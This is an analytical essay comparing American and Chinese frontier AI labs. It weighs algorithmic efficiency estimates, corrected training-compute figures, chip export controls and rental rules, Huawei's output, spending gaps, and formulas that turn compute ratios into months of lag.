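Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The researchers attribute +2.9 to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold, +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to the difference between Meta and OpenAI. The remaining −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. On these figures, the extra compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement.

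### Small models and the spread within labs

Technique matters much more for small models. In January 2023, one of the major developers needed about 10^23.1 operations to reach a corrected score of 15%. Nvidia later exceeded that score with 10^21.4, about 50 times fewer. Of this reduction of 1.7 orders of magnitude, shared progress contributed 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.8. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

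They also found large differences between models from the same lab. After they allowed for compute, developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On a mathematics test, the difference was 186-fold. Some of this spread may be misleading, because models trained for special purposes do badly on a general test, and wrong compute figures make models look unusually good or bad. But if part of the spread is real, a lab can't rely on its secrets to make every model efficient, and how its teams work may matter as much as what they know.

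### Is OpenAI more efficient than DeepSeek?

OpenAI would need only a little over a fifth of DeepSeek's compute to get the same score, according to a rough calculation from Mertens and colleagues' coefficients. The difference between the two labs is 0.805 − 0.282 = 0.523, and 10^(0.523/0.789) is about 4.6. Mertens and colleagues don't compare American labs with Chinese ones themselves.

This estimate is much too uncertain to rely on. OpenAI's coefficient has a standard error of 0.692, nearly as large as the coefficient itself, and DeepSeek's has a standard error of 0.224. The standard error of the difference depends on how correlated the two coefficients' errors are, but it can't be smaller than 0.692 − 0.224 = 0.468. Even at that minimum, the 95% range runs from DeepSeek being three times as efficient as OpenAI to OpenAI being 67 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

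The ratio also changes with the sample. It falls to 1.9 when the regression includes only the ten major developers and is 4.2 for the larger half of their models. Among those larger models, DeepSeek is as efficient as Google and about seven times as efficient as Meta. The data therefore don't show that American labs as a group have better techniques than Chinese ones.

### Doubtful compute figures

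Mertens and colleagues also overestimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute by a factor of about 18, which makes the model look far less efficient than it was. Their figure of 10^25.8 operations matches 6 × 671 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, using the parameter and token counts in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion parameters active for each token, and counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a little over half of DeepSeek's models in the data had an error this large, correcting it would by itself cancel OpenAI's 4.6-fold advantage.

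The MIT data's compute figure for OpenAI is probably too high as well. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they admit are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI instead estimated the size of the cluster, partly from satellite images, at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but large training runs usually reach only about a third of that. That implies a total of 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at most an eighth of the MIT figure. Even at full speed, 100,000 chips could have done only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 165 days.

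Both errors make a lab look wasteful, so they partly cancel in a comparison of OpenAI with DeepSeek. It is hard to say which lab would look more efficient after a full correction.

The errors also affect the main finding. Using Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 and leaving the other coefficients unchanged, compute's contribution to the total improvement of 2.5 over Llama 2 70B falls from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.2. Compute still accounts for most of the improvement, but no longer all of it.

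Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about the outside estimates, so they repeated their analysis without them. That left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, with a score of 73.2%. They again found that compute mattered most, attributing 1.5 of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B to it. (Their table gives the total improvement as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the scores imply 1.8.) This result depends on the inflated compute figure for V3. If compute is calculated from active parameters, its contribution falls to about 0.5, and the other 1.3 would be equivalent to using compute roughly 50 times as efficiently.

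In the case where the developer published everything needed to calculate compute, better methods and data seem to have mattered more than scale. But much of that improvement wasn't secret. Mixture-of-experts is a published way to save compute, and counting all of a model's parameters doesn't show this saving.

These corrections change one model at a time, whereas new compute figures would change all the coefficients. The researchers have published their data and code, so somebody could repeat the whole analysis with active parameters and newer estimates for closed models, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

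### What counts as secret sauce

The developer coefficient includes everything a company consistently does better than small developers, and some of this isn't secret. Mertens and colleagues mention good data, teacher models and skilled engineering.

Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text written in the style of textbooks, which should help on an academic test, and it published papers about the approach. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model that passed the 15% mark with so little compute, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The regression counts only the compute for the small model, so some of Nvidia's apparent skill is compute it had already used on the larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned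 from with about 3% of the training compute.

Experiments cause a similar problem, because the data cover only the compute used in the run that produced each model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, and that roughly 10% of this went on the final runs for released models. A lab that can afford more experiments will find better training recipes, which will make its final run look efficient. The regression would attribute that efficiency to secret technique, although the lab needed a lot of compute to find the recipes.

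On the other hand, the coefficient misses short-lived secrets. It is the same for all of a developer's models over two and a half years, so it measures a permanent advantage. If a lab kept a valuable method to itself for six months, most of the benefit would appear in ε for the few models it released in that time. Once other labs had the method, the benefit would count as shared progress. A series of such secrets could explain the whole Chinese lag without giving any American lab a large coefficient, so the study is better evidence against permanent secrets than against temporary ones.

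### Labs choose how much compute to use

A lab normally tests a recipe in small runs before deciding how much to spend on it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can mislead researchers who compare finished models. If labs save their biggest runs for their best recipes, large models are better partly because of the recipe, but a regression across models attributes that improvement to compute. If good methods instead lead labs to use less compute, the regression underestimates the effect of compute.

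Whitfill simulated a world in which methods improved by 45% a year. The standard analysis estimated the improvement at 16.5% when labs with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and at 93% when they tended to use less (−0.5). Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much the simulated labs differ.

The note predates the MIT study and criticises earlier work that treated all labs as equally good at any given time. Mertens and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving each developer its own coefficient, but that doesn't help when one developer has several recipes and gives the best one the most compute. An experiment that assigned compute to recipes at random would separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of compute, but only a few companies could pay for one at the scale of GPT-4.5.

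### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of progress in methods and data vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Gain in compute efficiency per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | Algorithms only, with data and model size held fixed |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, citing Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
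| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | Progress shared by the whole field, 2022–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% range 2–50×) | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | The most efficient models, 2023–2025, including post-training |

The lowest figure, from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, excludes improvements in data. The 2.7 figure comes from a study of 231 language models, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines with other estimates. The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is based only on models that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. These models benefit from every kind of improvement at once, including distillation from stronger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that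 some methods save more compute in larger runs, so no single rate will fit models of every size.

Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, researchers who change jobs can take little of a lab's advantage with them.

The rate at which methods improve also determines how many months behind an efficiency gap puts a lab. If OpenAI were 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek and methods improved threefold a year, DeepSeek would be about 17 months behind in technique. At tenfold a year, it would be eight months behind. An eight-month gap in technique would match the measured lag even without differences in compute, but that figure combines a very uncertain ratio with a very uncertain rate.

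### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the models' inference compute. When they added these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

This omission matters because reasoning was probably the most valuable secret of the period. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a lab spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. This helps explain how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search while probably using less compute to train it. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited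 data and varies with the benchmark, but it is larger than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured over two and a half years.

OpenAI therefore did have a technique that improved performance about as much as ten times the compute would, but DeepSeek published its own version within four months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) mentions a rumour in a footnote that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. In another footnote, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, a figure it calls speculative. Distillation may have saved DeepSeek some compute, but if the guess is roughly right, DeepSeek trained a similar model with about a tenth of OpenAI's compute, which makes it less likely that OpenAI has a lasting efficiency advantage.

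## How large are the gaps in chips and money?

By the end of 2026, the five largest American AI developers will average as much computing power as 1.37 million Nvidia B300 chips, according to estimates that Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP) published in December. The estimated average for the five largest Chinese developers is equivalent to 130,000 B300s. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

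Even at the low end, this gap is easier to establish than any American advantage in technique. Labs within each country also differ from the average. ByteDance has more compute than its domestic rivals, so OpenAI probably has more than ten times as much as a specialist like DeepSeek.

### Why the estimates differ

Other published ratios run from under 4 to 31, largely because they count different things.

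| Source | US compute relative to China's | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | 10 (6 to 18) | Average of each country's five largest developers, end of 2026 |
| Parrack | 9 | The two countries as a whole |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 | The two countries as a whole |
| IFP, no exports or smuggling | 31 | Compute each country would obtain in 2026 |
| IFP, B30A exports approved | under 4 | Compute each country would obtain in 2026 |

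The last two rows are scenarios for a single year's new chips. The other rows describe the compute that countries or labs already have, including Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought when the rules were looser. Still, the scenarios show how much depends on policy, since approving one type of chip would cut the American advantage in new compute by a factor of about eight.

The size of the chip gap also depends on whether analysts count chips by location or by user. Suppose a Chinese lab has 60,000 B300 equivalents at home and rents another 40,000 in Malaysia, while an American lab has a million. The ratio is about 17 to 1 by location but 10 to 1 by user. Counting by location also includes chips in the United States that do work unrelated to frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the United States hosted nearly three in four of the most advanced AI clusters in May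 2025, but American labs did not necessarily have the same share of the compute for frontier research.

Counting compute by user misses some of the compute that serves Chinese models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to their own customers. DeepSeek doesn't have to supply chips for those customers, so it can use more of its own for research, whereas a lab with closed weights has to find the compute for all its users.

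The ratio changes again if analysts count memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its own memory. Training depends mostly on arithmetic. But when a model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The table compares four chips using Nvidia's specifications.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit arithmetic (B300 = 100) | Memory bandwidth (B300 = 100) | Sales to China |
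|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 40 | about 40 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 6 | 50 | Blocked in April 2025, later allowed again |
| H200 | about 40 | 60 | US agreed to sales in December 2025 |
| B300 | 100 | 100 | Banned |

Nvidia made the H20 weak at arithmetic to stay within the export limits. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes orders from three Chinese companies for over 1.3 million of these chips. Together they are equivalent to about 78,000 B300s in arithmetic but 650,000 in memory bandwidth. A Chinese lab with many H20s is therefore much less disadvantaged in serving users than in pre-training. H20s also help generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

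### What China can buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the limits have changed repeatedly. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the original limits. When the government banned the H800 too, the company made the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed the decision that summer, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

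Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected H200 sales to help Chinese labs make up for their shortage of compute in the short term, but Beijing also had to approve the imports. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that for a time after the US decision to allow the sales, the Chinese government had not approved any. Officials had reportedly told labs to run their finished models on Chinese chips, and were considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. Beijing may therefore have chosen to accept some of the shortage to give domestic chipmakers customers.

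Chinese companies have also used American chips in other countries. Until November 2026, US rules on physical exports did not clearly stop a Chinese lab from renting a data centre in Malaysia, although taking the same chips into China would have been smuggling.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month.

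Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded during 11 hours of questioning in Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He then appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, where Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having put national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

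None of this establishes how many chips were smuggled. The uncertainty matters more for the Chinese total than for the American one, which is much larger. An extra 100,000 B300 equivalents at one of the top five Chinese labs would raise their average from 130,000 to 150,000 and lower the US-to-Chinese ratio from about 10.5 to 9.

The US government says that for Kimi K3, Moonshot bought systems with chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300, and also rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). According to the same report, Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If this is right, K3 is a poor example of what a Chinese lab can do without the best American hardware. However, the US government was also accusing Moonshot of distilling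 Claude, and the number of chips is unclear.

### The November rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end large-scale chip rental by Chinese labs. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. A Chinese lab therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

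"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate this figure for a chip, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H200 this gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

so the threshold is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing performance, so a lab could rent little more than a third of that cluster without triggering the licence requirement. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to spread a large order across several sites.

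The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so any effect on Chinese models will probably appear in 2027.

The rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement. The licence requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of how the buyer will use the chips, so a data centre that hides its real customers could still get them. Politics may also hinder enforcement. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The announcement by the BIS (2026), Commerce's export-control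 bureau, pointedly says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

### Huawei's output

If China loses access to American chips, it will have to rely on domestic ones, mainly from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates how far these could replace Nvidia's, using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

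| Year | Huawei AI chips (assumed) | Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's computing power grows faster. If the quality of Huawei's chips stayed the same, these figures imply that Nvidia's computing power triples in 2026 and quadruples in 2027. CFR adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That makes sense only if the increase is measured from 2025. It would then give 80 million chips, which is 20 times the output assumed for 2027 and would raise Huawei from 2% of Nvidia's computing power to 40%.

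Huawei's main obstacle is manufacturing. Its supplier SMIC can't buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment and is stuck at the 7-nanometre process, which TSMC introduced in 2018. Chips with smaller features provide more computing power for the same area and electricity.

These percentages don't measure the gap between American and Chinese labs, because Nvidia sells worldwide, American labs also use chips designed by Google and Amazon, and Huawei isn't the only Chinese chip designer. They were also forecasts, which CFR used to argue for keeping the export controls.

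Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. They accept that Chinese hardware is catching up in processing power and data transfer, but think that bottlenecks will keep China from overtaking the West. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "right behind us", but he has an obvious interest in persuading officials that restrictions achieve little.

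### Spending and revenue

American companies also have far more money. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Brookings gives a figure of $650 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, an average of about $160 billion each. That is about nine times what Alibaba has budgeted, which is $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

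The gap in spending is close to the tenfold gap in compute, but money may not be the whole explanation, because part of the gap in spending could be a result of the export controls. Companies don't budget for chips they can't buy, and Alibaba might well have planned to spend more if Nvidia could sell B300s freely in China. The American totals also include data centres for ordinary cloud customers, which aren't available to any frontier lab.

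The gap in money is even wider between the independent labs. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion in a single funding round, about 50 times the roughly $600 million that Z.ai and MiniMax had each raised a month earlier by listing their shares in Hong Kong. Anthropic also said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, while MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was about $53 million. These figures are almost a year old.

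Their business models explain some of this. Brookings links the commercial success of American companies to keeping their models closed and charging for access. The developer of an open-weight model has to compete with other companies selling access to it. Bresnick notes that Chinese developers still earn some revenue from deployments abroad.

A shortage of chips also reduces revenue, because a lab can't serve more paying customers than its chips can handle. The lab then has less money for its next cluster, and investors have less reason to make up the difference. Over several years, export restrictions can therefore leave a lab short of money as well as chips.

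### Which Chinese labs could buy more?

The large technology groups could buy more. IFP values the orders for H20s at over $16 billion, and press reports at the time named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as the buyers. They were willing to pay about $12,000 each for chips that do arithmetic at about 6% of a B300's speed, so they would very likely have bought better ones if they could.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, so he was probably right about money. But frontier training has become much more expensive since then, and Liang was speaking only for DeepSeek. IFP quotes the remark in an argument for stricter controls, which it supports by suggesting that the controls hurt.

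Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, described a similar problem at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Lin thought American compute might be 10 to 100 times greater. Lin said American labs put much of it into research on next-generation models, while Qwen needed most of its own to meet existing commitments. Alibaba is one of China's richest technology companies, so this is good evidence that money alone doesn't get a Chinese lab enough chips. Executives have a reason to blame hardware when their models are behind, but the companies' orders support what they say.

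A rough calculation helps separate the effect of export controls from that of limited money. The average top-five American developer has 1.24 million more B300 equivalents than its Chinese counterpart. At $40,000 per B300, the difference would cost about $50 billion, before buildings and electricity. This is close to Alibaba's whole three-year budget, so Alibaba could close much of the gap over several years if the rules allowed it. The $600 million from Z.ai's or MiniMax's listing would buy about 15,000 B300s, roughly a ninth of the current Chinese average. If the export controls were lifted, these two companies would very soon be short of money instead.

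Renting compute would let Chinese start-ups spread the cost, and most of the leading American labs also rent much of theirs. This is why foreign data centres matter so much to the start-ups. Moonshot reportedly expects much slower releases without them. A company that can already pay for foreign compute is limited by restrictions on access as well as by money, at least at its present size. Brookings judges that Chinese start-ups lack both chips and capital.

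State support could ease the shortage of money. IFP estimates that a cluster of B30As, the weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China, would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same processing performance and memory bandwidth, and thinks subsidies could easily cover the difference. But subsidising the extra 20% is much easier than paying for the whole cluster, so such subsidies would still favour companies that are already rich.

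Raschka's "budget and hardware constraints" therefore affect labs differently. Hardware is the tighter limit for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and was for DeepSeek when Liang spoke. Z.ai and MiniMax are limited by both. Money matters more for American labs, which can buy any chip on the market, although they still have to wait for manufacturers and power companies.

### Do the controls work?

Many of the people who produce these estimates want tighter controls. IFP and CFR both argue for them, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would lose those chips. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and the ratios of 7 and 9 from Wang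 and Parrack are close to Pilz and Khan's. But a large ratio doesn't prove that the controls caused it. American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese companies even without controls, because they have more capital and revenue.

Huang makes the main commercial argument against the controls, that they could give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can then use the revenue to improve its chips and software. In the long run, China might have a chip industry that American restrictions couldn't affect.

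This is a real risk, but selling more American chips might not remove it. Beijing already protects domestic suppliers by steering labs towards Chinese chips. According to Perry World House, officials have also told Chinese chip factories to buy half of their tools from domestic manufacturers. Huawei doesn't seem to lack customers now either, since Bresnick reports that China can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. As long as SMIC's factory capacity limits production, extra demand can raise Huawei's prices and encourage investment, but it can't quickly increase the supply of chips. Huang's argument is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for the current generation of models.

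Others doubt that restrictions can do much on their own. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when the Trump administration blocked the H20, accepts that such measures might slow China temporarily. It argues that the United States would gain more from keeping foreign talent and investing in education and research. A government can do both, but export controls take up political attention, and it could mistake a temporary delay for a lasting lead.

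The smuggling and rental cases are the strongest evidence that companies have found ways around the export controls. They are also evidence that chips matter, because companies would be unlikely to take legal risks for hardware they didn't need. Even imperfect controls can raise costs and limit the size of clusters a lab can build in one place.

DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence for two conclusions that many commentators drew from it, that the export controls had failed and that frontier AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had been able to sell in China for about a year. These chips had slower connections than the unrestricted version but the same arithmetic performance, so V3 mostly shows what a skilled lab could do under an export limit that was too loose. Allen told Congress that the claim about the controls had some merit but that the claim about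 chips was wrong.

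## Can better methods make up for fewer chips?

The average top Chinese developer has about a tenth of its American counterpart's compute, yet the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind. The gap is this short mostly because the whole field is moving fast, rather than because Chinese labs have much better methods. If current best guesses are right, a leading lab's effective compute, which combines its chips and the efficiency of its methods, grows tenfold in about seven months. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can therefore stay within a year of the leader if it learns the same methods soon enough.

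### From a compute ratio to a lag

Effective compute combines chips and methods in one number, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a chosen baseline. If a lab uses four times as much compute as last year, and its methods now need a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Suppose an American and a Chinese lab use equally good methods, but the American one has R times as much compute. The Chinese lab is then where the American lab was when its effective compute was R times smaller. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year,

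lag in years = ln R / ln g

With R = 10 and g = 12, the lag is 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Conversely, a lag of eight months corresponds to a compute ratio of 12^(8/12), or about 5, so a Chinese lab that far behind would be performing as if it had a fifth of the American lab's compute instead of a tenth.

### Current growth rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Company spending suggests a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance each year, so Anthropic's compute should be growing roughly sixfold a year and OpenAI's roughly 4.5-fold.

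How fast methods improve is much less certain. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, but the estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are around three to four times, and *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives about 4.5 times. MIRI's estimate of 60 times is an outlier, but it measures how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls, which is what matters most to a lab that is trying to catch up.

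The table combines these rates with fivefold growth in compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold compute gap | Ratio implied by a 4-month lag | Ratio implied by an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 17 months | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3× | 15× | 10 months | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 4.5× | 22.5× | 9 months | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 10× | 50× | 7 months | 3.7 | 14 |
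| 60× | 300× | 5 months | 6.7 | 45 |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the gap in chips alone would put Chinese labs seven months behind. That is within the measured range of four to eight months, so they would not need better methods than American labs. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the gap in chips would put them ten months behind, and they would have to make up a factor of between 1.6 and 4 in some other way to match the measured lag. The compute ratio is uncertain, but with tenfold gains, moving from the low estimate of 6 to 1 to the high estimate of 18 to 1 raises the predicted lag only from 5.5 months to 9.

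### If methods arrive late

The formula assumes that both labs have the same methods at the same time. If American methods take d years to reach China, and methods improve by a factor of e each year, the Chinese lab has an additional handicap of e^d, and

lag in years = (ln R + d ln e) / ln g

With e = 10 and g = 50, each month of delay adds about 0.6 months to the lag. If every method took four months to reach China, as the one behind o1 did, the predicted lag would rise from seven months to more than nine.

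If the compute gap already accounts for seven months of an eight-month lag, the average delay in methods can be only about a month and a half, which leaves little room for long-lived American secrets unless Chinese labs have some offsetting advantage. Distillation may well be one, because it lets them benefit from compute that American labs have paid for. If distillation cut the effective compute gap from 10 to about 3, a four-month delay in methods would produce a total lag of six months. We therefore can't tell from the lag alone whether know-how spreads almost instantly, or spreads slowly while Chinese labs make up the difference by copying.

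### Is ten the right ratio?

The tenfold ratio covers all the compute that labs use, including for serving customers, whereas the formula strictly requires training compute. Individual training runs may differ by more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which it gives a figure, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵, or 50 times less. At the central rates, that would mean a lag of a year, but CAISI measured eight months. Grok 4 is a poor benchmark for American efficiency, however, because Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. The V4 Pro figure also leaves out post-training.

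The ratio could also shrink without any extra chips if Chinese companies pooled the ones they have. In a scenario by AI Futures Project, China puts chips worth 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The ratio is then at most 2, and the formula gives a lag of about two months, but AI Futures Project expects three to six months. China's chips are still divided among many companies, including some, such as Meituan and Ant Group, whose main business isn't AI.

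The labs' compute may not keep growing this fast either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top American labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, which can continue only until they use most of it. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the labs slowed to that rate, the same tenfold gap would mean a lag of almost nine months instead of seven, because the leader would have needed longer to build its advantage.

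Ahmed reported that a nine-month lag was possible. At the present rates, that would require the ratio of American to Chinese compute to rise from 10 to about 19, meaning Chinese labs would lose nearly half their compute relative to American ones. This is conceivable if they lose their foreign data centres.

### Three ways to catch up

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Epoch AI essay from April 2026, Ho asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match or overtake them. The lab would need something that helps it more than it helps the leaders, because a method that makes every lab twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged.

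A lab with fewer chips could try to invent better methods faster. The shortage gives it a reason to take risks on ideas that save compute, and Ho cites DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO as signs of excellent judgement. A lab whose training runs are many times larger wastes many times more compute when a risky idea fails, so it may prefer proven methods. But the richer labs can run more experiments and pay for more talent. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. He also notes that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. He concludes that the richer labs are more likely to innovate faster.

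Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing one, and it can be quick. After DeepMind released its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can copy too, especially from labs that publish. Ho therefore doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap. He adds that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others hasn't removed their need to do research.

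Ho finds the third route, distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger lab's models), the most promising because it mainly benefits the weaker lab, but his evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself, but the 1.5-billion version scored only 28.9%. Olmo 3, from Lambert's institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

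He concludes that labs short of compute probably can't make up the whole gap, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. This is compatible with a lag of only a few months, because Chinese labs can stay seven months behind by keeping pace with the field, while they would need an advantage of their own to draw level.

### Are Chinese labs 4 to 7 times as efficient?

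Azhar and Petrovic make a much stronger claim for Chinese methods. In the essay that Huxiu published in Chinese translation, they estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence per unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

Azhar and Petrovic start from the compute deployed in each country. The American total was three times China's in 2023 and nearly eight times by the beginning of 2026. At the end of 2025, China had about as much as the United States had two years earlier. They estimate that Chinese AI services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western providers, and they assume that China uses half its compute to serve customers. That leaves Chinese labs with roughly the training compute that American labs had in the middle of 2023, so their models should be at least two years behind. Azhar and Petrovic put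 the actual lag at six to eight months and attribute the difference to efficiency.

Converting the unexplained 16 to 24 months into compute roughly reproduces their result. If compute grows about 2.7-fold a year, that gap corresponds to 4 to 7 times as much compute.

The two-year expectation is the weak point because it assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant, as the essay acknowledges. It therefore compares Chinese labs using 2025 methods with American labs using 2023 methods. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a cautious estimate, methods became nine times as efficient over those two years. An American lab that trained a model in late 2025 with a 2023 budget would also have beaten the prediction, so most or all of the 4-to-7-fold gain could be progress that both countries share.

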